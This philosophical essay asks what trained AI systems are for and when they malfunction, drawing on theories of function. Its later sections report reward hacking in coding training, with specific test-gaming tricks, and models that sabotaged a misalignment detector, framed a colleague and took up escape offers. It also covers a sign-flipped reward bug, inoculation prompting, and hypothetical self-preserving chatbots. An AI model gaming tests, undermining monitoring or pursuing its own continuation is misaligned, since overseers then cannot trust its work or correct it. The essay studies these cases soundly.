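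For most AI systems, no such negotiation has taken place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards that people *would* agree on, which would also cover situations that an actual agreement left out. They criticise theories based on what people would endorse on reflection because it is unclear how to put them into practice, but hypothetical agreement seems open to much the same criticism. Somebody has to work out what the parties would have agreed to, and for a commercial chatbot that will usually be a member of the developer's staff.

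Someone also has to decide which role a system has before its standards can be applied. Some of the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back wanted a companion rather than an assistant, and a good companion may take your side when a good assistant would point out that you are wrong. If the developer assigns the role, its intention settles much of the function before the negotiation starts, but if users assign it, we are back to the claim that current use fixes function, and to the problem of deciding which uses count.

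The standards a system ought to meet can also differ from what it is for. The residents of a town might agree, after a fair discussion, that chatbots should report tax evasion to the authorities. If a company had built a chatbot for confidential conversations, and customers had bought it for that purpose, it would break the town's rule whenever a user admitted to hiding income. The town could fine the company or ban the product, but it would be strange to call the chatbot faulty.

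## Theories that combine intention, use and selection

What a trained system is for plausibly depends on its developers, its training process and its users. Theories that rely on only one of these seem to get some cases wrong, so several philosophers have combined them. To compare the combined theories, suppose a developer trains a model to predict text, adds a standing instruction to answer questions, and sells it to museums as a chatbot for factual questions. A visitor asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but the training text repeated the myth more often than it corrected it, so the chatbot answers "Yes", which is a good prediction of text but a wrong answer to the question.

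### Functions that come from a maker's purpose

MacIntyre (2015) explains in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* that Millikan distinguishes direct proper functions from derived ones. A direct proper function, such as a heart's, comes from what the thing's ancestors did, while a derived one comes from whatever produced the thing. For example, chameleons have a mechanism whose direct function is to match their skin to their surroundings, because the mechanism did this for their ancestors. If a chameleon sits on an unusual rock, its skin may take on colours that no chameleon has had before. This colouring has no ancestors, but it has the derived function of matching the rock because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching skin to surroundings.

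Tools get functions in a similar way. People have inherited mechanisms for forming purposes and acting on them, and a tool that someone makes for a purpose takes its function from that purpose. This is why Sundback's first zipper already had the function of joining cloth. If a tool works well and people copy it for that reason, the copies acquire a direct function too. Millikan holds that the two functions usually coincide, and that every tool has the function its designer intended. On MacIntyre's reading, this includes tools that nobody ever uses.

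The chatbot therefore has the derived function of answering factual questions, which it failed to perform when it said "Yes". The model's internal mechanisms might also have the direct function of predicting text, because training kept whatever predicted text well. But Millikan's definition requires copying, and calling a weight a copy of its own earlier value stretches the term. If we allow it anyway, the mechanisms performed their function even though the chatbot failed to perform its own. Millikan can accept this, since she thinks one device can have conflicting functions.

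Preston objected that Millikan's theory, as she later expanded it, assigns functions too widely. Glasses need a nose to rest on in order to correct vision. If a thing acquires a function whenever something else uses it to perform its own function, then one function of noses is to hold up glasses. Millikan replied that she had never counted such uses as proper functions.

### Preston's two kinds of function

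Preston recognises two kinds of function. One is Millikan's proper function, which depends on history. The other, which she calls a system function, is the philosopher Robert Cummins's role function. A part's role function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of a larger system we choose to explain. The heart's role function is to pump blood, because that is how it contributes to circulation, however hearts came to exist. Cummins thought that functions can't explain why an organ exists, since something else might have done the same job. He made an exception for artefacts, because what a tool does can give people a reason to make it.

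Role functions suit things whose current use played no part in their history. Manufacturers make plastic bottles to hold drinks, but some people hang them up as bird feeders. Similarly, a museum might download a model that its developer trained only to predict text, and use it to answer visitors' questions. Answering questions would be the model's role function in the museum, though its training and its developer had nothing to do with that job.

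Role functions depend on what a thing actually contributes, which makes failure hard to explain. The chatbot that said "Yes" contributed nothing to informing the visitor. A pluralist can still call the answer a malfunction if developers have made more chatbots because earlier ones answered questions, since answering questions is then a proper function as well. Artiga objects that this multiplies functions, since a hammer would have two with exactly the same content, one because of its history and one because of what it contributes now. He adds that neither kind covers a device that has never worked, such as an amulet. Preston accepted this limitation in 2003 because she thought no theory could satisfy every demand.

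Millikan, like Preston, calls herself a pluralist, so they disagree mainly about artefacts. Preston thinks most artefact functions are role functions, while Millikan thinks makers' intentions always give artefacts proper functions.

### Plans for using a thing

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from what people do with artefacts. A use plan is a series of actions towards a goal, at least one of which involves handling the artefact. The plan for the chatbot is to type a question, read the answer and believe it. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, quotes their conditions in full. In outline, someone justifiably ascribes a function to an artefact, relative to a use plan, if and only if:

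(I) she believes that the artefact has a certain capacity when people follow the plan, and that if the plan succeeds, this is partly because of that capacity;

(C) she can justify these beliefs; and

(E) the people who developed the plan intentionally selected the artefact for that capacity and passed the plan on to others.

Houkes and Vermaas's ICE theory is named after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionary theories it draws on. As Artiga notes, it is primarily a theory of when people are justified in ascribing a function to something, not of what it takes for something to have one.

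A museum's director meets the conditions if the developer has told her that the chatbot answers factual questions and how to use it. Buyers can rely on a maker's word, but engineers typically justify their beliefs about what a device can do by explaining how it works, often with the help of tests on a prototype. The chatbot's developer can't explain in any detail how the network arrives at its answers, so the developer's justification consists almost entirely of tests. If these included few questions about popular myths, the developer may not have been justified in believing that the chatbot could answer them.

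Suppose the director now learns that the chatbot often gets myths wrong. She no longer believes that it has the capacity to answer questions about them, so by condition (I) she can't say that answering them is its function, or that its wrong answers are a malfunction. De Ridder raises this problem with the example of a phone whose microphone a practical joker has removed. Once the owner finds out, he no longer believes that the phone can carry his voice, but it is still a broken phone.

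De Ridder's solution is to allow the user to believe either that the artefact has the capacity *or that it should have it*. "Should have it" could mean that the phone would have had the capacity if the joker had left it alone, or that it ought to have the capacity given what the designers said. Only the second meaning supports the museum director's complaint, because nobody tampered with the chatbot and it could never answer the question. Her complaint therefore depends on how the developer described the chatbot.

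De Ridder thinks that people are entitled to rely on designers' descriptions because designers are usually competent and face sanctions if they aren't. The entitlement has limits. Someone who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks hasn't built one, whatever he intended, because nothing supports the belief that it could fly. The chatbot's developer is in a much better position because its product answers many questions correctly, but the developer's competence is mostly in producing and testing systems rather than in understanding how they work.

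### Central and marginal functions

Artiga proposes a single kind of function with two aspects. On his Dual-Aspect Theory, an effect F is a paradigm function of an artefact if and only if

1. the artefact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type did F, and
2. some agent with control over the artefact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

An effect that meets only one of these conditions is still a function, but a marginal one, just as an emu is still a bird, but far from typical. The first condition doesn't require competition. Artiga thinks his umbrella would have the same function if it were the only model ever sold.

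The second condition requires control because a passing thought shouldn't be enough to give something a function. Someone who decides that the Eiffel Tower is a bird's nest doesn't change what the tower is for. But Artiga understands control very broadly. If he knows that plants in his own garden trigger his neighbour's allergy, and he deliberately leaves them uncut, he has given them the function of annoying the neighbour. By the same reasoning, a developer who discovers that a chatbot's habit of asking follow-up questions keeps people talking, and deliberately leaves the habit alone, has given it the function of keeping people talking.

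The theory sorts the chatbot's effects as follows:

| Effect | Does an agent with control intend it? | Do people reproduce the chatbot because of it? | Status | Artiga's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | Yes | Yes, once sales lead to more copies | Paradigm function | A hammer driving nails |
| Sounding sure of itself, which wins buyers without anyone noticing | No | Yes | Marginal function | A totem pole strengthening a group's identity |
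| Predicting the lottery, which one visitor wants it to do | Yes | No | Marginal function | An amulet protecting against the evil eye |
| Warming the room where its computers stand | No | No | No function | A rock blocking the wind |

The "Yes" about the Great Wall is a failure at the first of these, so the theory supports the director's complaint. When the developer released the chatbot, answering questions was only a marginal function, since it had not yet led anyone to make more chatbots of that type. But a marginal function also sets a standard, so even the first museum could justifiably complain.

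The lottery case is a problem here, as it was for the current-use claim. A visitor who can type into the chatbot has control over it in Artiga's broad sense, so her intention is enough to give it a marginal function. Houkes and Vermaas would avoid this by requiring some evidence that the thing can do the job, which also prevents anyone from giving a tea bag the function of travelling to the Moon. Artiga rejects the requirement because a phone with a ruined motherboard would lose its function too. He adds that people rarely intend to use tea bags for space travel. This reply works well for tea bags but less well for chatbots, because people often ask chatbots for things that no chatbot can do.

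Capraru, like Artiga, attempts a unified theory. *Teleological functional explanations* proposes one definition for both evolved and intended functions, based on why a thing exists and how it is supposed to help its producers reach the states they tend towards.

### Parts that nobody designed

Philosophers developed these theories mostly with ordinary tools in mind. People choose the parts of such tools but not the parts inside a trained network. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks therefore have no functions derived from intentions. An engineer can intend a part to do something only if she has some belief about how it works, and engineers lack such beliefs about a network's components.

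*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, tries to answer this argument. It defines deployment functions at two levels:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

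The first definition gives the chatbot the function of answering factual questions, even though the developer trained it to predict text. The second extends this function to the chatbot's parts, whether or not anyone knows what they do.

The model for this is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. In 2017, Jackson and colleagues traced this durability to minerals that form plate-like structures, which resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, so on the deployment account the minerals' function is to form the plates. Similarly, the chatbot might contain a group of artificial neurons that register which country a city is in. If doing so helps the chatbot answer questions, that is the neurons' function, and they misrepresent Lyon if they register it as being in Belgium.

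This seems a good reply to Hurshman. If the Romans' purpose for the whole wall can give a function to minerals they knew nothing about, a developer's purpose for a chatbot can do the same for its neurons. But the concrete example leaves open whether history matters. If Roman builders kept the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the minerals help to explain why the recipe survived, and the selected-effects theory gives them the same function. The two theories differ only about parts that help but weren't kept because they help.

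Suppose "no" follows questions more often than "yes" in the training text, and training therefore strengthened a part of the network that pushes yes-or-no answers towards "no" whatever the subject. The museum's visitors mostly ask about popular myths. On 1,000 of their questions, the rest of the network is evenly divided, so this push decides the answer. If the right answer to 600 of them is "no", the chatbot gets 600 right, compared with about 500 if it had guessed at random. A travel agency installs the same chatbot, but the right answer to 600 of 1,000 such questions there is "yes", so the chatbot gets only 400 right.

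On the deployment account, pushing towards "no" is the part's function at the museum, where it contributes to correct answers, but not at the agency. But the part helps the museum only by accident, since nobody designed, chose or kept it for that purpose. The loose nut that happens to correct an engine's valve also helps by accident, and it too would have a function on this account.

A defender can point out that the account is mainly meant to explain what a network's parts represent. The part pushes the same way whatever the question, so it carries no information about myths and doesn't represent anything about them. This weakens the objection, but the part still has a function it got by accident. The defender could add the condition that a part has a function only if someone kept it because it helped. If the museum had tried several versions of the chatbot and chosen this one for its good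 score, the part's contribution would no longer be accidental. But this makes function depend on history again, which the account was supposed to avoid.

History may also be necessary to explain how a component can malfunction. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, deployment functions differ from role functions here because the system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning, not just playing a different role. But the definition gives a function only to parts that contribute, and the neurons that register countries no longer contribute anything if a disk error scrambles them. To call their contribution characteristic, we need to know either that they made it last week or that the same neurons still make it in other copies of the system. Either is enough, but the first is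 a fact about history (though not about training), and the second compares the neurons with others of their type.

### A learned objective as a part

A learned objective can be one of the parts nobody designed. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot further on visitors' ratings, and the resulting network chooses answers by estimating how much they will please the visitor. True answers please visitors who know the facts, so the estimate usually helps the museum. On the deployment account, the estimate therefore has a function, even though nobody intended the chatbot to please people.

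When a visitor believes the myth about the Great Wall, the estimate favours "Yes". If this part's function is to steer towards pleasing answers, it is working properly even though the chatbot as a whole is failing, but if its function is to steer towards true answers, it is failing too. Both descriptions fit what the part usually does for the museum, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. The same problem arose with the frog and the fly, but here it concerns present use.

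A learned objective that never helps with the deployed task is easier to classify, because it has no deployment function. If the network also tried to keep itself in service, and this contributed nothing to answering questions, that aim would be a side effect, like the hum of a laptop's fan, though possibly a dangerous one. A system that pursued that aim instead of answering questions would be malfunctioning, even though none of its parts was supposed to prevent this.

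### What interpretability researchers want to know

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that deployment functions suit their work better than functions based on training. The researchers want to predict failures, correct faults and build models that serve people better, so they ask how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now. That contribution may differ from what training strengthened the component to do.

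This is a good argument about what should count as an error. A researcher improving the chatbot for the museum will treat "Yes" as a mistake, however well it predicts text. But she may need the training history to predict the next mistake. The chatbot will probably repeat other myths common in its training text, just as McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better when the right answer was probable text. She may also need to know that the push towards "no" came from a peculiarity of the text rather than any knowledge of myths. Otherwise, she might recommend the chatbot to the travel agency.

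### Humans and AI together

A theory could also assign the purpose to people and the AI system jointly. Cappelen and Dever (2021) raise this option in *Making AI Intelligible* when discussing what makes a system's output a claim that, for example, a loan applicant is a high risk. They suggest that the answer depends on the system's purpose, which they say could come from its designers' intentions, from whatever promotes its own survival (or the nearest equivalent for an AI), or from the human-AI system as a whole. They don't argue for any of the three.

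For a commercial chatbot, the survival option gives much the same results as the market definition, because the chatbot stays in service as long as customers pay for it. The joint option differs more from the market definition. Suppose a museum curator reads each of the chatbot's answers before the visitor sees it, and corrects a wrong "Yes" to "No". The curator and the chatbot together have answered correctly. The chatbot's job in this museum may be only to draft answers quickly, in which case an occasional wrong draft need not be a malfunction. The same wrong answer would be a malfunction in a museum where the chatbot's answers go straight to a screen.

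The joint option therefore makes a system's function depend on how people divide up the work, which seems right. It also implies that the curator has a function, much as noses do in Preston's objection, but this is less absurd because the curator has agreed to check the answers.

It is harder to say which humans belong to the whole. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a bank trains a system to predict which borrowers will default, and then changes the training signal to reflect how much money each mistake costs. The retrained system may make more mistakes but lose less money. Suppose a missed defaulter costs the bank $10,000 and wrongly refusing a good borrower costs $500:

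| | Missed defaulters | Good borrowers refused | Total mistakes | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | 20 | 40 | $210,000 |
| After retraining | 5 | 55 | 60 | $77,500 |

The retrained version does its job better if the whole consists of the system and the bank. This is much less clear if the whole also includes the applicants, because 35 more of them don't get loans they would have repaid.

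Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing, among their options, the purpose that would let interpreters gain the most knowledge, though they think it far from obvious which one this is. For the museum's chatbot, the principle seems to favour answering questions over predicting text, because visitors learn more by taking its answers as claims about the world than as evidence of what people tend to write. But it doesn't seem to favour the developer's purpose over a purpose that the museum and the chatbot share, since visitors would take the answers as claims about the world under either one.

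### When the sources disagree

The developer, the museums and a user may each favour different behaviour. Suppose the developer intends the chatbot to give true answers. Most museums renew their licences because its answers sound confident, though their directors believe the reason is accuracy. A quiz writer uses it to produce plausible wrong answers for multiple-choice questions, so a confident "Yes" about the Great Wall is ideal for her.

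| Theory | Its judgement of the confident "Yes" | How it treats the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan's proper functions | Fails the developer's purpose, but does what led museums to renew | Excludes the quiz writer's purpose and allows the others to conflict |
| Preston's pluralism | Depends on the kind of function and the larger system | Lists the functions |
| ICE | Fails on the visitors' plan and succeeds on the quiz writer's | Assigns a function relative to each plan |
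| Dual-Aspect Theory | Fails at one marginal function and succeeds at two others | Ranks paradigm functions as more central, but here there are none |
| Deployment functions | Fails at the museums' task and succeeds at the quiz writer's | Excludes training and lists the purposes |
| Cappelen and Dever's options | Depends on which source one chooses | Lists the sources and offers a principle for choosing |

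Millikan excludes the quiz writer's purpose because she thinks a user's intention gives a function to the user's behaviour, not to the tool. MacIntyre adds that an artefact's function comes from whatever most directly and fully explains why people keep reproducing it. This would favour sounding sure as the chatbot's function, since that is why the museums keep paying for it. But Millikan also holds that the designer's purpose always remains a function of the tool, so her theory supports both the developer who wants to make the chatbot more hesitant and the salesman who wants to leave it alone.

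The ICE theory excludes the quiz writer's purpose only as long as she keeps it to herself. If she explains her method on a forum for quiz writers, its members can justifiably ascribe that function to the chatbot relative to her plan. De Ridder allows a new use to establish a proper function once it has gradually become widespread and standard, but this doesn't determine what happens to the old function if both uses continue.

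The Dual-Aspect Theory usually provides a ranking, because most artefacts have an effect that people intend and that is also why people reproduce them. No effect of the chatbot meets both conditions. The developer and the directors intend true answers, but these aren't why the museums renew. The museums renew because of the confident tone, which nobody intends, and only the quiz writer wants wrong answers. Even if the chatbot had a paradigm function, that wouldn't show that the developer ought to give it priority in repairs, because Artiga calls a function paradigmatic when it explains more about the artefact.

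De Ridder's point about relying on a designer's word suggests a better reason to rank the purposes. The museums relied on the developer's description of the chatbot, and the visitors relied on the museums. The quiz writer relied on nobody's word. If the next version answers her question correctly, she loses a useful source of wrong answers but has no complaint against the developer. The museums would have no complaint either if it sounded less confident, because the developer never promised a confident tone. This reasoning ranks true answers first, but it is based on what the developer told people, which may differ from what the developer intended.

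## What each answer says about the gap between specified and learned objectives

A developer's wishes don't reach a model directly. The developer writes some of them down, a training program computes a reward or loss that is meant to reflect them, and the model learns something from that signal. The gap between the specified objective and the learned one can therefore open at three steps:

- the writing step, from what developers want to what they write down
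- the reward step, from what they write to what training rewards
- the learning step, from what training rewards to what the model learns

An early OpenAI experiment went wrong at the first two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The reward came from a program that learned to predict which of several summaries paid labellers would choose. The written instructions called for accurate summaries that covered the important points, but did not mention copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

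The labellers preferred the model's copied summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers disagreed, and OpenAI's post about the work explained that labellers could work very quickly by picking whichever summary copied. So the team's written instructions left something out, and the labellers replaced them with a quicker test at the reward step. Little went wrong at the learning step, because the model learned roughly what earned the reward. Copying also kept 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before this training.

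### Malfunction or disappointment

If the developer's intention fixes the function, a gap at any of the three steps can make the system malfunction, because the intention comes before all of them. The copying model fails as a summariser if the team wanted summaries that conveyed the overall message. Some people treat the written text as the standard instead. On their view, an omission at the writing step may disappoint the developer, but it doesn't make the system malfunction, because the model did nothing that the instructions forbade.

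The selected-effects theory places the standard for correct function later in the process. On the signal reading, a system is supposed to do what the training signal responded to, so only the learning step can contain a malfunction. If a developer writes the wrong specification, or her labellers reward the wrong behaviour, the result is a working system that she doesn't want. On the mechanism reading, none of the three steps can contain a malfunction, and a system can malfunction only if it is damaged later.

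Users' endorsement is separate from the steps that lead from a developer's intention to a trained model. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking all night, writes that down, rewards it and gets it. There is no gap at any step, but the users may still have grounds to complain if reflective endorsement is the standard. Users can also be happy with something no developer wanted.

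### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers chose the happiest of four continuations. They had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

Happiness alone makes a poor target. When the researchers trained a model on a mock version of the task with no other constraint, it wrote things like "instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the text that the original model would have written:

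score = reward − β × drift

Here β sets how much the drift matters. One day somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Negating the whole score would also have paid the model for drifting, which usually ends in gibberish. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well, and the second reversal undid the first for that term:

score = −reward − β × drift

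The model now had every incentive to write what the labellers liked least, in fluent English. Given enough training, a correctly scored model gives each continuation a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

and the bug put a minus sign in front of the reward. With invented numbers, suppose the original model writes something cheerful with probability 0.6, something gloomy with probability 0.399 and something explicit with probability 0.001. Let the rewards be 1, −1 and −5, and let β be 0.5. With the correct sign, about 99% of the continuations become cheerful. With the wrong sign, about 88% become explicit, although these began as one in a thousand. Gibberish stays rare because its original probability was close to zero.

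The real model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only after training had finished.

Only the reward step failed. The written instructions expressed what the team wanted well enough, and the model learned what the code rewarded. For an intentionalist, the model was malfunctioning as soon as it learned to write this way. On the signal reading, it was working very well, and writing a happy ending would have been a malfunction.

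That sounds absurd, but a selected-effects theorist can point out that the training program did malfunction. It was ordinary software, and if the team had kept earlier versions because they rewarded happy text, then rewarding happy text was its function, and the reorganised version failed to do it. This places the fault in the program, which is what the team has to repair. A theorist who follows Millikan can go further and say that the model derives its function from the program, so the model's function is to write cheerfully.

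The model had no customers, so neither current use nor market success gives it a function. If a company had borrowed it to generate offensive text for testing a children's web filter, the same outputs would have been correct for that use. The labellers would presumably, on reflection, have endorsed that use more readily than the one they were working on.

### Reward hacking in production training

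In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The study examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes the design, which Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. The model writes programs, and training rewards it when they pass their tests. A program can pass without solving the problem by defining "equal" so that every comparison comes out true, quitting before the tests run with a code that signals success, or altering the test report so that failures count as passes. The researchers told the model about these hacks either in the prompt, which asked it not to use them, or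 by first training it on invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described them. After training, they tested the model in situations unrelated to passing tests, including opportunities to disrupt a monitoring system, to frame a colleague and to take up a coded offer to help it escape.

The hacking spread to other misbehaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to the news site The Decoder, when researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human ratings made the model well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model had to carry out tasks rather than chat.

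The researchers then told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced the spread to other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training its Claude models.

The spread is less certain for other models. In the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, several models learned to hack reliably, but their misbehaviour elsewhere was uneven. The worst of those trained on invented documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of direct questions about alignment. Six runs with different instructions about hacking did not clearly reproduce the benefit of inoculation, and models given the inoculating instructions misbehaved most on two of the tests. A reply under their post accepts that low rates and wide error bars make this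 result hard to interpret.

The study is an awkward case for intentionalism because the researchers chose coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were hackable, to see what would follow. If they intended the model to misbehave, its hacks fulfilled its intended function. Engineers likewise intend a crash-test car to hit a wall, but nobody concludes that the function of its brakes is to fail to stop it. The intentionalist should judge the model by its task within the experiment, solving programming problems, and by that standard the hacks were failures.

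The hacks and the sabotage also arose at different steps. Training rewarded the hacks directly, so on the signal reading the model worked properly when it used them. Training did not reward sabotage of safety research, which came along with the hacking, much as a habit of asking about cooking came along with a reward for asking about tax. On the selected-effects theory, the sabotage therefore has no function. It might be a malfunction, but only if it stopped the model from doing something that training would have rewarded, such as passing tests for the detection tool. If nobody had written such tests, it is unclear on this theory whether the model's most alarming behavior was a malfunction.

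### A new instruction with the same reward

Inoculation prompting leaves a faulty reward in place and changes the instructions to match it, whereas developers would usually improve the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe this as changing "our instructions to align with our oversight". They tested the method in supervised fine-tuning, where only the requests change and the solutions in the training data stay the same. This makes the comparison cleaner than in Anthropic's study, because in reinforcement learning a new instruction can also change which solutions the model tries.

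Wichers and colleagues trained models on solutions that all passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. One group trained on ordinary requests followed by these solutions, and the other on requests for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. The researchers then gave both groups ordinary requests and checked their solutions on two further tests that the models could not see. The second group, the inoculated models, cheated less and solved more problems than the first. With two of the four instructions tried, they even did better than the original model. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in a certain programming language, worked much worse.

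Part of the explanation may be that training has less to change when the request explicitly asks for cheating. Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.2 on an ordinary request and 0.9 when asked to cheat, and training continues until it cheats 99% of the time on whichever request it sees. The log-odds of cheating must rise by 6.0 if it trains on the ordinary request, but only by 2.4 if it trains on the explicit one. If half of the 2.4 comes from weights that matter only when someone asks for cheating, the model trained on the explicit request will cheat on 45% of ordinary requests, compared with 99% for the model trained on ordinary requests.

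This explanation fits the finding that instructions which drew out more bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But it is incomplete, because in the fifth case the model didn't cheat before training even when asked, and the instructions still worked. The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on agreeing with users' arithmetic mistakes, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

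These results do not favour intentionalism, even though the developer's words changed what the model learned. The developer always intended the released model to write honest code, and the words would have had the same effect if someone had pasted them in by mistake. Dubiński and colleagues describe an instruction that another team used for inoculation, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and no developer who used it wanted a malicious assistant. The instruction works as part of the situation in which training strengthens a behaviour. This fact about selection history explains the learned objective but does not show what the objective should have been.

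The results are also a problem for the signal reading. In Anthropic's study, a hacked test earned the same reward whether or not the instructions allowed hacking. If the reward alone fixes the function, the two models have the same function, yet what one learned spread to sabotage and what the other learned largely did not. A theorist describing what training favoured has to include the circumstances as well as the reward. Perhaps training strengthened "cheat when asked" in one model and "cheat despite being told not to" in the other.

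MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation, as Dubiński and colleagues report it, is that the model has already learned to associate cheating with bad character from the text it first trained on, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association. Golechha and colleagues similarly describe a shift from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". They suggest that the weaker models in their reproduction may not have associated hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does, which would explain why misbehaviour spread less consistently.

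Whichever explanation is right, the three steps affect one another. Banning hacking opened a gap at the reward step, because training rewarded what the text forbade. Permitting it in the text closed that gap, and the gap at the learning step shrank too. According to The Decoder, strict bans on hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. A developer who can't repair a reward may therefore do better to admit its faults in the training instructions than to forbid the model to exploit them. The specification need not become a mere description of the model, as long as the permission applies only during training and the developer's standing document still forbids hacking.

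The change may not go as deep as ordinary tests suggest. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a few answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with thousands of harmless examples. When a question used the unusual format of those few answers, a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. To inoculate other models, they trained them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one of the ten runs, but seven of the models gave the name in at most 1% of replies when no such instruction was present. With the instruction restored, the successfully inoculated models gave the name nearly every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often had a similar effect.

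These experiments suggest that training lowers the loss partly by changing a model's general tendencies and partly by teaching it to behave differently in particular contexts. Inoculation reduces the general change but can leave the context-specific behavior in place. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers is closer to reinforcement learning. After that training, the original instruction brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, and in another model it was part of a change that lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

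### The cases side by side

| Case and step where it went wrong | Developer's specification | Selection history | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying summariser (writing and reward) | Fails what the team wanted, but follows the written instructions | Works | Labellers approved, though the researchers did not |
| Model with the flipped reward (reward) | Malfunctions | The model works on the signal reading, but the training program malfunctions | No users or buyers, and few people would accept it on reflection |
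| Coding model's hacks (reward) | Malfunction | Work | Fail anyone who needs working code |
| The same model's sabotage (learning) | Malfunction | No function, and a malfunction only if it prevents something training would reward | Fails the researchers who asked for help |
| CoinRun agent running past a coin (learning) | Malfunctions if the coin was the intended goal | Malfunctions on the signal reading, works on the mechanism reading | No users to judge it |
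| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 (reward) | Malfunction | Works, so far as ratings rewarded it | May have a function on the market claim, but most users would probably reject it on reflection |

Every system here fails its developer's specification, if that means what the developer wanted. This makes the specification the most natural basis for a complaint, but it can't distinguish a model that learned exactly what training rewarded from one that learned something else. Selection history distinguishes them well. By that standard the flipped-reward model "works", so an engineer knows to look for a bug in the training code, whereas the CoinRun agent needs different levels to train on.

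### Succeeding at the wrong thing

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. If a trading program is trying to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour, he writes, is characteristically unintended but still competent. He compares it to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target rather than a nuclear plant that melts down, and to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

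This is a reason to be wary of calling misalignment a malfunction, a word that suggests worn parts, declining performance and damage that doesn't spread. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system with the wrong objective might work against the people who try to correct it. In Anthropic's study, the model weakened a tool it was helping to build for detecting models like itself.

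The word could also mislead engineers about precautions. If a pump fails one time in a hundred and a spare fails independently at the same rate, both will fail one time in 10,000. Two copies of a model with the wrong objective may both go wrong in the same one situation in a hundred, so the second copy adds almost no protection.

The usual reply is that a thing can be skilful at producing the wrong results, because a standard of correctness determines only which results count as right. In an autoimmune disease, immune cells attack the patient's own tissue very efficiently, and doctors still call this a malfunction of the immune system. Similarly, the model with the flipped reward wrote fluently. Baker's definition of malfunction also allows that the artefact may be doing something else well.

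The reply seems right about the meaning of the word, but "malfunction" still covers too little. A system with a dangerous objective may do everything it is supposed to do for years. One of the customer-service chatbots described earlier gave accurate answers only as a means to its objective of staying in service, so there is no failure to report as long as accurate answers serve that objective. Carlsmith counts a system as fully aligned only if it wouldn't misbehave on any input that the laws of physics allow. A system can fall short of that standard without ever malfunctioning. Gabriel and colleagues' notion of improper functioning fits such a system better, because it applies when a system does its job by an unintended mechanism.

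It is fair to call a misaligned system's unwanted behaviour a malfunction when the question is whether the system did what it should. But this doesn't show how capable the system is or whether it will resist repair. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic didn't consider the models in its study dangerous, because standard safety evaluations could still detect their behaviour, though this could change as models grow more capable. That judgement is about what the models could do and hide, which a theory of function doesn't cover.

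### What to test against

If the developer's specification is the standard, testers should compare the system's behaviour with that document. Comparing one page of the flipped-reward model's output with the labellers' instructions would have revealed the fault. The copying summariser would have passed, because testing against a document can't reveal what its writers forgot to include. For an inoculated model, testers need the document that applies after release, because the training instructions permit hacks.

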